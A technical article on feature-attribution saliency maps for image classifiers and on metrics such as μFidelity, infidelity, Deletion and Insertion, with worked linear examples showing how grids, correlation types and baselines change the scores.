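# Measuring the quality of saliency maps: fidelity, stability and distance metrics for feature-attribution methods

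## The five attribution methods and the problem of judging them

Feature attribution techniques explain a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a score. For an image classifier, the parts are usually pixels, and the scores, laid out in the shape of the image, form an attribution map (often called a saliency map or heatmap). Engineers use these maps to debug networks, and doctors could use them to see which part of a medical scan led to a network's recommendation. Dozens of techniques now exist, and they often give different maps for the same prediction. Since nobody knows the correct scores, researchers compare the techniques using metrics, which are numerical tests of properties that a good map should have.

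Let f(x) be the score that a trained classifier gives an image x with d pixels for one class, usually the class it predicts. An attribution method takes f and x and returns d numbers, one for each pixel. Papers mostly use the score before the softmax, the last step of a classifier, which turns raw scores into probabilities. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used raw scores in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* because the probability of a class can also rise when the scores of the other classes fall.

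The five methods below all use the gradient ∇f(x), which gives the rate at which the score changes when each pixel changes slightly. All five also appear in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues, 2022), which studies attribution maps for networks whose output never changes by more than the distance the input moves.

### Five ways to turn a gradient into a map

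Saliency is the earliest of them. Simonyan and colleagues started from a linear classifier, where the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance, and approximated a deep network by a linear one in the immediate neighbourhood of the image. The weights of that approximation are the gradient, so the map is

Saliency(x) = |∇f(x)|

A gradient map shows which pixels need to change least to move the score most. A colour image has three values per pixel, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest of the three gradient magnitudes. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) added the three up instead, so two maps of the same image can differ even when the method has the same name.

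Raw gradients of deep networks are noisy. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, moved an image by a step too small for the eye to notice and recorded the partial derivatives for a single pixel along the way. The derivatives changed a great deal, although the network classified every image on the path correctly. Their remedy was an average over n noisy copies of the image:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(x + εᵢ), with εᵢ drawn from N(0, σ²I)

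Here each εᵢ is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and the map gives the slope of the score averaged over a neighbourhood of the image. Smilkov and colleagues thought the maps looked best with σ at 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. If a pixel has gradient +3 on one copy and −3 on another, the formula gives 0, whereas averaging the two Saliency maps gives 3, because Saliency uses absolute values. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, define SmoothGrad as the average of any chosen map over noisy copies, which allows both versions.

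Gradient-times-Input multiplies each derivative by the value of the pixel itself (⊙ stands for multiplication pixel by pixel):

Gradient-times-Input(x) = x ⊙ ∇f(x)

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) report in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that people first multiplied the gradient by the input to get sharper maps. Shrikumar and colleagues describe the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if one set the input to zero. A pixel with value 0 always scores 0. If 0 encodes black, as Smilkov and colleagues point out, the map of a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball.

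The slope at the image itself can mislead when the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is z for positive z and 0 otherwise. This function climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so Saliency and Gradient-times-Input both give a score of zero to the only feature there is. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a reference input x′ to x:

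IG(x) = (x − x′) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇f(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the example, with x′ = 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the feature gets 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the rise in the output. In general, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness, so the map divides the difference between two outputs among the pixels.

For images, the reference input is often a black image. Many papers call it the baseline, a word that papers on metrics also use for the values that replace removed pixels. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points, and completeness helps check whether there were enough points. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) uses 500. It also illustrates a weakness caused by the factor x − x′. With a black reference, the map for a photograph of a killer whale leaves out the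 black parts of the whale.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, went to a different place in the network. A convolutional network passes the image through layers of small filters, and each layer outputs a stack of channels, which are grids of numbers that record where in the image some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the last such layer, averages the gradient over the grid of each channel k to get one weight αₖ, and adds up the channels with these weights:

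αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂f/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

Grad-CAM(x) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ)

where Aᵏ is channel k and Z the number of cells in its grid. The map shows where the patterns that raise the class score occur. The final ReLU discards negative values; without it, Selvaraju and colleagues found, the maps sometimes covered more than the intended class. The result has the size of the layer's grid, 14 × 14 in the standard networks VGG and AlexNet, and bilinear interpolation stretches it to the size of the image. An image of 224 × 224 pixels thus has one computed value for every block of 16 × 16.

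The methods differ in whether their scores can be negative, which matters a good deal when computing metrics. Saliency and Grad-CAM never return a negative score. The other three do, but the sign doesn't mean the same thing in all of them. In a Gradient-times-Input or Integrated Gradients map, a negative score marks evidence against the class. In a SmoothGrad map, it means only that a brighter pixel would lower the class score, which is also expected when the network correctly recognises a dark ball on a bright background. For this reason Smilkov and colleagues preferred absolute values on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, but found the sign informative on MNIST, where handwritten digits are always white on black. Ancona and colleagues left Saliency out of their comparison because absolute values hide negative evidence. For example, if two pixels contribute +3 and −3 to the output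 of a linear model, removing both changes nothing. The signed scores correctly add up to 0, but the absolute scores add up to 6.

The methods also differ in resolution. Neighbouring pixels in a Grad-CAM map have nearly equal scores. In an example from Selvaraju and colleagues, the map can locate a cat but cannot show that the stripes made the network choose "tiger cat". The highest-scoring pixels of a Grad-CAM map form a compact patch, while those of a raw gradient map tend to be scattered over the image. There is no reason to expect a network to respond to a missing patch as it does to missing scattered pixels.

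### The linear case

For a linear model f(x) = w·x + b, the gradient is w at every point. Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input or along a line therefore does not change it, and the pixel-level methods all have closed forms.

| Method | Scores | Resolution | Map for f(x) = w·x + b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saliency | absolute | pixel | the absolute values of w |
| SmoothGrad | signed | pixel | w |
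| Gradient-times-Input | signed | pixel | w ⊙ x |
| Integrated Gradients | signed | pixel | w ⊙ x, for x′ = 0 |
| Grad-CAM | never negative | coarse grid, enlarged | none, as there is no convolutional layer |

The methods fall into two groups even here, where the model is fully known. Ancona and colleagues explain the split with a model of an investor's capital after ten years, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where the investor has put $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second. Saliency and SmoothGrad give scores of 1.05 and 10, which are the right ones for deciding where to put the next dollar. Gradient-times-Input and Integrated Gradients reverse the order of the two features, giving $105,000 and $10,000, the amount each investment contributes to the total of $115,000. Ancona and colleagues call the first kind of attribution local and the second global, and they think people usually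 want the global kind from an explanation.

The linear case also has a key, at least for the second question. Setting any group of features to zero lowers the output by exactly the sum of their products wᵢxᵢ. For curved functions, *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) studies all methods that meet three common requirements: completeness, a score of zero for any feature that never affects the output, and scores that add up when two models are added together. For a smooth f, every such method returns a gradient multiplied by x − x′, plus a remainder that vanishes when f is linear. The paper's bound on the remainder grows with the curvature of f and the number of features, so it allows large disagreement between methods on an image with many thousands of pixels.

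### Why nobody can mark a map right or wrong

Early papers judged saliency maps by looking at them. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 images and reported that SmoothGrad gave more coherent maps than Integrated Gradients or the plain gradient. In a coherent map, for example, the highlights fell on the object and not on the background. Smilkov and colleagues said they relied on visual inspection because there was no ground truth for a quantitative test.

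Adebayo and colleagues tested whether attribution maps depend on what a model has learned. They took Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, and replaced its learned weights with random ones, block by block from the output downwards. The Gradient-times-Input and Integrated Gradients maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, still showed the bird's structure after several blocks had been randomised. In a second experiment, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and on MNIST both methods' maps still showed the digit. The multiplication by the input x seems to be responsible, since the product inherits the shapes in the image almost regardless of the gradient. An edge detector, which uses no network, produces pictures strikingly similar to some attribution maps. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed these tests because their maps changed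 when the model changed. Passing rules out one gross failure, but a map can pass and still be inaccurate.

An accurate map can also look wrong, because the network may really rely on the background. Sundararajan and colleagues mention an image of a cabbage butterfly where the map highlighted both the butterfly and the leaf it sat on. Ancona and colleagues argue that people favour explanations close to their own expectations over ones that may describe the network better. They illustrate this with a handwritten zero. Integrated Gradients gave high scores to the empty middle of the digit, which seems sensible because a zero has no strokes there, but a simpler method that blanks out one pixel at a time did not. When they removed pixels in order of score, the simpler method's choices had the larger effect at first, but Integrated Gradients overtook it after about 20 pixels.

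A better understanding of the network would probably not settle which scores are correct, because the same difficulty arises with functions that anyone can read. Take f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, x₂) at the point (1, 3), with (0, 0) as the reference input. The output is 1. Setting either variable to zero lowers it by 1, and so does setting both to zero. No pair of scores can match all three effects, because one number per feature is too little to record interactions. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while the Shapley–Shubik method, from the theory of cost sharing, gives each variable ½. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss this example and admit that preferring either method is somewhat subjective. Ancona and colleagues prove a general version of the result for Gradient-times-Input, Integrated Gradients and three related methods, whose scores match the effect of removing every possible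 group of features only if the model behaves linearly.

When a trained network's map disagrees with a test, the map may be wrong, the network may have learned something odd, or the test may have used an image unlike any in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical evaluation that would separate these causes, so they turned to axioms. Axioms have not settled which method is best either. According to Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the question of which of two conflicting methods is correct is usually ill-posed because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers.

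### What the metrics measure, and two kinds of correlation

Researchers have no correct map to compare against, so they test saliency maps indirectly. They can remove pixels and check whether the output changes in line with the scores. μFidelity does this by measuring the correlation between the summed scores of the removed pixels and the drop in the output. They can also change the image slightly and check whether the map stays the same, or measure the distance between two maps of the same image. Only the removal test compares the scores with the network's behaviour, so an edge detector, which ignores the network, could do very well on the other two.

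Many of these tests end with a correlation between two lists of numbers, and the choice between two kinds of correlation can decide the outcome. Pearson correlation works on the values. For lists a and b with means ā and b̄ it is

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²)

and it equals 1 when the points (aᵢ, bᵢ) lie on a rising straight line. Spearman correlation, ρ, is the same formula applied to ranks: replace the smallest value by 1, the next by 2 and so on, and only the order counts.

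A four-pixel map, A = (1, 2, 3, 14), can be compared with B = (1, 2, 3, 4) and C = (3, 2, 1, 14). B has the same order as A, so its Spearman correlation with A is ρ = 1, but its Pearson correlation is only r = 0.85 because it lacks the one large value. C has the large value but reverses the other three, which gives r = 0.96 and ρ = 0.2. The closer match to A is therefore C under Pearson correlation and B under Spearman. Smilkov and colleagues observed that real gradient maps, like A, have a few pixels with far higher values than the rest, and capped those values at the 99th percentile so that the maps would not come out almost black.

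Rank correlation also depends on whether one keeps the signs. Flipping the signs of the first and third entries of A gives (−1, 2, −3, 14), whose Spearman correlation with A is 0.4, or 1 if one takes absolute values first. In the junco experiment, Adebayo and colleagues compared Integrated Gradients and Gradient-times-Input maps before and after randomisation. The rank correlation reflected the visual similarity when they used absolute values, but with signs it went to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers. The same maps therefore look insensitive to the model with absolute values and highly sensitive with signs. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) repeats the randomisation test on its own image classifier and reports greater similarity under absolute Pearson correlation than under absolute rank correlation. A few scores that stay large after randomisation could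 produce this gap.

Attribution methods often disagree on how to rank features. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median Spearman correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Methods can disagree without any of them being broken. In the model with the two investments, Saliency and Gradient-times-Input have a Spearman correlation of −1, and each correctly measures a different quantity.

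## How μFidelity is computed

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, introduced μFidelity under the name faithfulness. They computed the correlation over many random sets of features, all of the same size:

μFidelity(x) = corr( Σᵢ∈S g(x)ᵢ , f(x) − f(x[S → x₀]) ), over sets S of k features

Here g(x)ᵢ is the score of feature i, and x[S → x₀] is the input with the features in S set to their baseline values x₀. Bhatt and colleagues applied the formula to tables of data, such as hospital records, where each column is a feature. Their baseline was either zero or the average of the training data.

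### The steps for an image

Images have too many pixels for this to work well directly, so they are usually divided into a grid. Xplique, the open-source library Serrurier and colleagues used to generate their maps, computes μFidelity as follows.

1. Divide the image into a grid, 9 × 9 by default, and treat each cell as one feature. Without a grid, the program computes the original metric on single pixels.
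2. Draw a random subset of the cells. Its size is fixed, by default at 20% of the image.
3. Add up the scores of all pixels in the chosen cells.
4. Replace those pixels by the baseline, by default 0, run the network on the altered image and record how far the class score has fallen.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, by default 200 times, and compute the correlation between the 200 sums and the 200 falls.
6. Do this for every test image and average the correlations.

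The result lies between −1 and 1, and higher is better. Each image counts equally in the average, regardless of how large its scores are. Each subset requires one run of the network, so 200 subsets on each of 1,000 images take 200,000 runs. The choice of subsets does not depend on the map, so the same runs can be used for all five methods.

Serrurier and colleagues also removed 20% of the features and averaged over 1,000 test images. They used a 20 × 20 grid for FashionMNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes) and CelebA (photographs of faces), and a 9 × 9 grid for ImageNet and a collection of cat and dog photographs. Each subset therefore has 80 of the 400 cells in the larger grid, or 16 of the 81 in the smaller one. They ran the test once with zeros as the baseline and once with uniform noise. They don't list the number of subsets.

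### A four-pixel example

For example, the linear model f(x) = w·x with w = (−4, 3, 2, 1) outputs 6 for the image x = (0, 1, 1, 1). With a zero baseline, removing pixel i lowers the output by wᵢxᵢ, which is 0, 3, 2 and 1 for the four pixels. There are six subsets of two pixels.

| Removed pixels | Fall in output | Saliency sum | SmoothGrad sum | Gradient-times-Input sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
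| 1, 2 | 3 | 7 | −1 | 3 |
| 1, 3 | 2 | 6 | −2 | 2 |
| 1, 4 | 1 | 5 | −3 | 1 |
| 2, 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3, 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Pearson correlation with the fall | | −0.2 | 0.91 | 1.0 |

Gradient-times-Input scores perfectly here because its attributions equal the falls in the output. Saliency does worse than chance because it gives its highest score to pixel 1, which has the steepest gradient but is already 0, so setting it to 0 changes nothing. SmoothGrad keeps the sign of the gradient, so the weight of −4 puts pixel 1 at the bottom of the order, which is correct for this test but only by luck. If the weight had been +4, the SmoothGrad and Saliency maps would have been identical and both would have scored −0.2, although the falls in the output would have been the same.

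For a linear model, the correlation over all subsets of a given size equals the Pearson correlation between the map and the list of single-pixel effects. For Saliency in this example, that is the correlation between (4, 3, 2, 1) and (0, 3, 2, 1). The subset size makes no difference because drawing k out of d features multiplies the covariance and both variances by the same factor, k(d − k)/(d − 1), which cancels. If the subset size does affect the result in a real network, either the removed features interact or too few subsets were sampled.

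Subset size affected the scores in Bhatt and colleagues' experiments. On MIMIC, a dataset of intensive-care records, they tried subsets of 10 and 20 features. With the zero baseline, DeepLIFT, a method related to Integrated Gradients, fell from 0.84 to 0.43 at the larger size, and from first to third of six methods. Integrated Gradients went from 0.66 to 0.68. Three of the six methods scored higher with the larger subsets and three scored lower, although Bhatt and colleagues write that faithfulness rises with subset size until the subset can hold all the informative features. They also warn that a sample of subsets may give an inaccurate estimate.

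Because μFidelity is a correlation, it does not detect errors in the scale or offset of the scores. Multiplying every score by 10 leaves it unchanged. So does adding 10 to every score, since all subsets have the same size and every sum rises by the same amount. μFidelity is undefined for a map with the same score everywhere, because the sums never vary and the formula divides by zero. Grad-CAM can produce such a map when its final ReLU sets every score to zero. The program must then skip the image or assign it a value, such as 0.

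The highest achievable μFidelity also depends on the network. Consider f(x) = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ at the image (1, 1, 1, 1). Removing pixels 1 and 2 lowers the output by 1, as does removing 3 and 4, while removing any other pair lowers it by 2. For any four pixel scores that are not all equal, the correlation over the six pairs is exactly 0. No attribution method could do better, because the effect of removing a pixel depends on which other pixel is missing. Serrurier and colleagues point out that μFidelity, being a correlation, allows comparisons between networks as well as between methods. The units do allow this, but networks in which pixels interact less can reach higher scores. A higher score for one network can therefore mean that its maps are more accurate or that its behaviour is easier to summarise with one number per pixel.

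### What the grid does

On a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, each cell of a 9 × 9 grid is about 25 × 25 pixels, so a subset of 16 cells blanks out about 10,000 pixels. Blanking out 10,000 single pixels chosen at random would make the subsets too similar. Suppose a dog covers 10,000 of the 50,176 pixels, or about 16 of the 81 cells. A random fifth of all pixels contains about 2,000 dog pixels, give or take 36, so every subset removes practically the same share of the dog. A subset of 16 cells contains about 3 dog cells, give or take 1.4, so some subsets remove half of the dog and others almost none of it, which provides the variation needed to measure a correlation.

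Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, give another reason to remove regions. Removing scattered pixels removes little information, because the pixels around them remain and look much the same. The researchers therefore removed square patches. However, a photograph with 16 large squares blanked out is unlike any image the network was trained on.

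The grid also makes μFidelity insensitive to the fine detail of a pixel-level map. Only the sum of the scores in each cell counts, so shuffling the 600-odd scores within a cell does not change μFidelity. For signed maps, the sum can also be misleading, because positive and negative scores cancel.

A small linear model with six pixels in three cells shows how much this can matter. Cell A has weights (3, −3) and pixel values (1, 0), like an edge detector on an edge. Cell B has weights (1, 1) and pixel values (1, 1), and cell C has weights of 0. Removing A, B and C one at a time lowers the output by 3, 2 and 0. The SmoothGrad scores sum to 0, 2 and 0, since the two scores in cell A cancel, while the Saliency scores sum to 6, 2 and 0. The correlations with and without the grid are as follows.

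| Map | Single pixels | Cells |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saliency | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Gradient-times-Input | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The grid reverses the ranking of Saliency and SmoothGrad, even though the model, image and maps are the same. SmoothGrad ranks lower because its sum over a cell gives the change in the model's output if every pixel in the cell became brighter by the same amount, and that change is zero in cell A. Gradient-times-Input scores can also cancel, but in a linear model they cancel exactly where the effects of the removed pixels do, so the cancellation does no harm. In a deep network, the scores only estimate those effects. If the errors in a cell of 600 pixels are large compared with the true total, the sum may be mostly error.

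Summing the scores in each cell loses little information from a Grad-CAM map. In the ResNet50 networks that Serrurier and colleagues used for the photographs, the last convolutional layer has a 7 × 7 grid, so a Grad-CAM map has 49 computed values, fewer than the metric's 81 cells. The map's scores are never negative and change slowly from pixel to pixel, so the sum over a cell is close to the middle value times the number of pixels. A 9 × 9 grid therefore tests all methods at roughly the resolution of Grad-CAM. On the FashionMNIST pictures, which measure 28 × 28 pixels, a cell of the 20 × 20 grid has only two pixels on average, so scores of opposite sign can cancel much less. A method that scores best on one dataset therefore won't necessarily score best on the other, even if its maps are equally good on both.

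### Details the formula leaves open

Two programs can follow the formula above and return different numbers because they use different types of correlation. Bhatt and colleagues used Pearson correlation. The formula in Xplique's documentation has only "Corr", which could mean Pearson or Spearman. The difference is small in the four-pixel example, where Saliency scores −0.26 with Spearman correlation and −0.2 with Pearson. It can be larger when one cell dominates. If 200 subsets of 16 cells are drawn from a grid of 81, about 40 of them contain any given cell. When most of the attribution and most of the effect are in that cell, Pearson correlation mainly compares those 40 subsets with the other 160 and comes out high. Spearman correlation depends much more on the order within each group, which the other 80 cells determine. Before comparing μFidelity scores from two papers, it helps to check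 in the code which correlation each paper used.

Xplique also accepts a function as the baseline, which can return random values. It calls the function with a single input, but the documentation does not specify whether it draws new values for every subset. If it draws them once per image, all 200 altered copies use the same noise image as their baseline. If it draws new values for every subset, the output also changes in ways that no map could predict, which lowers every correlation. For example, if this noise accounts for half of the variance in the output drops, a map that predicts the other half perfectly scores only √½, or about 0.71.

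The choice of output also affects which methods score best, and there is no consensus on it. According to a note in Xplique's *API* pages, papers often compute μFidelity from logits (the raw scores before the softmax), and Deletion and Insertion from probabilities. In a network with two classes and one logit, a fall from 8 to 4 lowers the probability by less than 0.02, from 0.9997 to 0.982, while an equal fall from 4 to 0 lowers it by 0.48. With probabilities, the subsets that bring the network close to changing its prediction therefore dominate a Pearson correlation. A Spearman correlation would be the same for both outputs in this case, because a larger logit always gives a larger probability. With many classes, even the order can change, since the probability of a class also depends on the scores of the others.

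Quantus, another software library for evaluating explanations, offers μFidelity under the name Faithfulness Correlation. It prints a warning, visible in Quantus' *Tutorial Metric Parameterisation Analysis*, that the result is likely to be sensitive to the baseline value, the subset size and the number of runs.

### Sampling error

There are more than 10¹⁶ possible subsets of 16 cells out of 81, and the program samples 200 of them. When the true correlation is near zero, an estimate from n independent draws has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.07 for n = 200 and 0.23 for n = 20. With 200 subsets, a μFidelity of 0.1 on a single image is therefore well within the range that chance can produce for a map unrelated to the network's behaviour. Halving the standard error takes about four times as many subsets.

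Averaging over 1,000 images reduces the error from the choice of subsets from 0.07 to 0.07/√1000, or about 0.002, if the subsets are drawn independently for each image. The test images are also a sample, and a map may be good for one image and poor for another. If the true correlations vary between images with a standard deviation of 0.2, which is an assumed but reasonable figure, the standard error of the mean rises to √(0.2² + 0.07²)/√1000, or about 0.007. Most of this error comes from the differences between images, so using more images would reduce it more than drawing more subsets. Some published scores for ordinary networks are within 0.002 of zero, so even their sign is uncertain.

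A small standard error means only that another run with the same settings would give nearly the same mean. The six-pixel example had no sampling error because the calculation covered every subset, yet the grid still lowered SmoothGrad's score from 0.81 to 0.19.

### Sensitivity-n and infidelity

Ancona and colleagues had already used a correlation of this kind. Their criterion, sensitivity-n, requires the scores of any n features to add up to the change in the output when those features are set to zero. When n is the total number of features, this is the completeness property of Integrated Gradients with a zero reference. No method meets the requirement for every n on a nonlinear network, so they measured how close each method came by correlating the summed scores with the output changes over subsets of size n, and repeated this for different values of n. μFidelity with a zero baseline and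 no grid is one point on the resulting curve. The other points are also informative because, as Yeh and colleagues explain, small subsets test whether the scores capture the importance of individual features, and large ones test whether they capture the joint importance of many. A method that does well with subsets of 1% of the features and badly with subsets of 50% has probably missed interactions, which a single score at 20% cannot show.

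Yeh and colleagues replaced the correlation by a squared error. Their measure, infidelity, is

INFD(x) = E[ (Σᵢ Iᵢ g(x)ᵢ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ]

where I is a random perturbation subtracted from the image and E is the average over its draws. Lower is better. They had two reasons for the change. They wanted to allow perturbations other than setting features to a fixed baseline, such as adding noise to the baseline or drawing it at random. And a squared error is easier to minimise than a correlation, so one can work out the best possible map.

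Finding the best map is a linear regression, in which the changes in the output are the data to be fitted, the perturbations are the explanatory variables and the scores are the coefficients. The best map therefore depends on the perturbations. If each one changes a single pixel by a vanishingly small amount, the best map is the gradient. If each one sets a single pixel to zero, multiplying the best map by the input gives the effect of blanking out each pixel alone. A particular random choice of subsets of pixels gives the Shapley values of cooperative game theory. Yeh and colleagues present this as a strength, because it unites seemingly unrelated methods. But the choice of perturbation also largely determines which method scores best, so an infidelity score means very little without a description of the perturbation.

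Unlike μFidelity, infidelity checks the magnitudes of the scores. Multiplying the Gradient-times-Input map of the four-pixel example by 10 makes its predictions ten times too large. μFidelity stays at 1.0, but infidelity rises from 0 to 864 if the scores are summed directly, which amounts to replacing I in the sum with 1 for a removed pixel and 0 for the others. The factor of 10 is harmless to someone viewing a heatmap, which is usually rescaled first, but the magnitudes matter to someone who wants to read off how much a region contributed to the output.

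The formula of Yeh and colleagues also differs from μFidelity in multiplying each score by the change in its pixel before summing. This treats the scores as slopes, whereas μFidelity treats them as contributions. In the four-pixel example, removing pixel 1 changes it by 0, so its Saliency score of 4 drops out of the sum. The Saliency map then predicts all six falls correctly and has a perfect infidelity of 0, although its μFidelity is −0.2. If any of the bright pixels had a negative weight, Saliency's absolute values would cause errors. Yeh and colleagues recommend comparing local and global methods separately, but μFidelity tables usually put them side by side.

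### Deletion and Insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced Deletion and Insertion in *RISE*, a paper on a method that explains a classifier without using gradients. They were looking for an automatic alternative to judging a map by whether it highlights the pixels that people consider important. Deletion removes the pixels in order of score, highest first, and records the output along the way. If u is the set of the k highest-scoring pixels, the k-th point on the curve is

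Deletion(k) = f(x[u → x₀])

and the score is the area under the curve. A good map finds the decisive pixels early, so the output falls fast and the area is small. Insertion starts from an image that consists only of baseline values and restores the pixels in the same order, so here a large area is good. By default, Xplique computes the Deletion curve in 10 steps with a baseline of 0.

In the four-pixel example, Gradient-times-Input removes pixels 2, 3, 4 and 1 in that order, and the output goes from 6 to 3, 1, 0 and 0. The area under the curve is 1.75 when the output is plotted against the removed share of the image and the points are joined by straight lines. Saliency removes pixel 1 first, which leaves the output unchanged. Its outputs are 6, 6, 3, 1 and 0, and the area is 3.25. The table adds Insertion and the two other measures, with infidelity again computed from the unmodified scores.

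| Map | μFidelity (higher is better) | Infidelity (lower) | Deletion (lower) | Insertion (higher) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient-times-Input | 1.0 | 0 | 1.75 | 4.25 |
| The same map times 10 | 1.0 | 864 | 1.75 | 4.25 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.91 | 8 | 1.75 | 4.25 |
| Saliency | −0.2 | 8 | 3.25 | 2.75 |

Deletion and Insertion use only the order of the pixels, so SmoothGrad does as well as Gradient-times-Input, although its score for pixel 1 is wrong by 4. In this example the two areas always add up to 6, the output for the full image, so Insertion adds no information to Deletion. In a real network, one area does not determine the other. If a photograph shows two dogs, the network may still recognise a dog with either one removed, so the Deletion curve stays high for a while, and restoring one dog to an empty image may be enough to bring the score back.

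The Deletion and Insertion areas depend heavily on the highest-scoring pixels. A mistake among the lowest-scoring pixels affects only the end of the curve, where the output has often stopped changing, whereas the random subsets of μFidelity draw on all parts of the image equally. With a fixed baseline, Deletion and Insertion have no sampling error for a given image, because the map determines which pixels to remove, but every map needs its own runs of the network. The areas are also in the units of the output, so a network whose logits are twice as large will have areas twice as large for the same maps. Serrurier and colleagues therefore used Deletion and Insertion only to rank methods on one network at a time, and used μFidelity in their main comparison between networks.

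These measures can contradict each other even when they are used correctly. In the table, infidelity ranks Saliency above the enlarged Gradient-times-Input map, while the other three measures rank the enlarged map higher. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, trace such reversals to different interpretations of what an explanation claims. They sorted eight measures by the claim each one tests. μFidelity, which they list as faithfulness correlation, and infidelity test whether the scores track or predict changes in the output. Deletion-type measures test whether the output depends on the top features, and Insertion tests whether those features are enough to produce a high output. In their view, an attribution map alone does not show which of these claims is intended, so whoever chooses a measure has to justify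 the choice by what the map is for.

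## How zero and uniform baselines favour different methods

μFidelity, Deletion and Insertion all need a baseline to replace the pixels they remove. Zeros and uniform random noise are common choices, and it would be natural to expect similar results from both. For a linear model one can work out exactly which map each baseline rewards, and the two maps can differ so much that a method goes from a perfect μFidelity to a negative one while the model, the image and the map stay the same.

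### The map that μFidelity rewards

Take a linear model f(x) = w·x + b and a fixed baseline x₀. Replacing the pixels in a set S lowers the output by

f(x) − f(x[S → x₀]) = Σᵢ∈S wᵢ(xᵢ − x₀ᵢ)

Each pixel therefore has its own effect, cᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − x₀ᵢ), and the effect of a set is the sum of its pixels' effects. μFidelity measures the correlation between these sums and the sums of the attributions aᵢ over the same sets.

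To compute the correlation, let Zᵢ be 1 if pixel i is in S and 0 if it isn't. When S is a random choice of k out of d pixels, each Zᵢ has variance k(d − k)/d². Any two of them have covariance −k(d − k)/(d²(d − 1)), which is negative because a place taken by one pixel is no longer free for another. Adding up the terms for all pairs of pixels gives

Cov(Σᵢ Zᵢaᵢ, Σᵢ Zᵢcᵢ) = k(d − k)/(d(d − 1)) · Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄)

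The variances of the two sums have the same form and the same factor in front, so the factor cancels in the correlation:

μFidelity(x) = corr(a, w ⊙ (x − x₀))

The right-hand side is an ordinary Pearson correlation across the d pixels, whatever the subset size. With a grid, the same formula holds for cells, with scores and effects summed over each cell. Spearman correlation does not simplify this way, because the ranking of the sums can depend on k.

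A perfect map for μFidelity is thus w ⊙ (x − x₀), up to a positive factor and an added constant, so it depends on the baseline x₀. Bhatt and colleagues left the choice of baseline open. They mention an input for which the model's output is near zero, the mean of the training data, and a baseline learned with a generative model. The best map can differ between these baselines.

For a linear model with a zero baseline, the perfect map is w ⊙ x, which both Gradient-times-Input and Integrated Gradients with a zero reference return. Uniform noise on [0, 1] replaces a pixel with ½ on average, so its expected effect is wᵢ(xᵢ − ½). A black pixel, which has no effect under a zero baseline, now has an expected effect of −½wᵢ, while a mid-grey pixel has an expected effect of zero.

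The proof uses linearity only to split the effect of a set of pixels into a separate effect for each pixel. It therefore also holds for a nonlinear model without interactions, f(x) = Σᵢ hᵢ(xᵢ), where the effect of pixel i is hᵢ(xᵢ) − hᵢ(x₀ᵢ). Integrated Gradients with x₀ as its reference returns exactly these differences and scores 1. Gradient-times-Input generally doesn't, even with a zero baseline, because it only uses the gradient at the image. Deep networks do have interactions, so for them the formula shows the direction in which a baseline shifts the scores, but not their values.

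### The four-pixel example under uniform noise

In the four-pixel example, w = (−4, 3, 2, 1) and x = (0, 1, 1, 1). The table compares the scores under zero, uniform-noise and white baselines. The white baseline replaces every removed pixel with 1.

| Baseline | Expected fall for pixels 1 to 4 | Saliency | SmoothGrad | Gradient-times-Input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 0, 3, 2, 1 | −0.2 | 0.91 | 1.0 |
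| Uniform noise on [0, 1] | 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.58 | −0.2 |
| White | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.77 | −0.96 | −0.77 |

When noise replaces the zeros, Saliency and Gradient-times-Input swap scores exactly because of the first pixel. This pixel is black and has a weight of −4, so brightening it with noise lowers the output by 2 on average, more than for any other pixel. Saliency gives this pixel the highest score, while Gradient-times-Input gives it the lowest.

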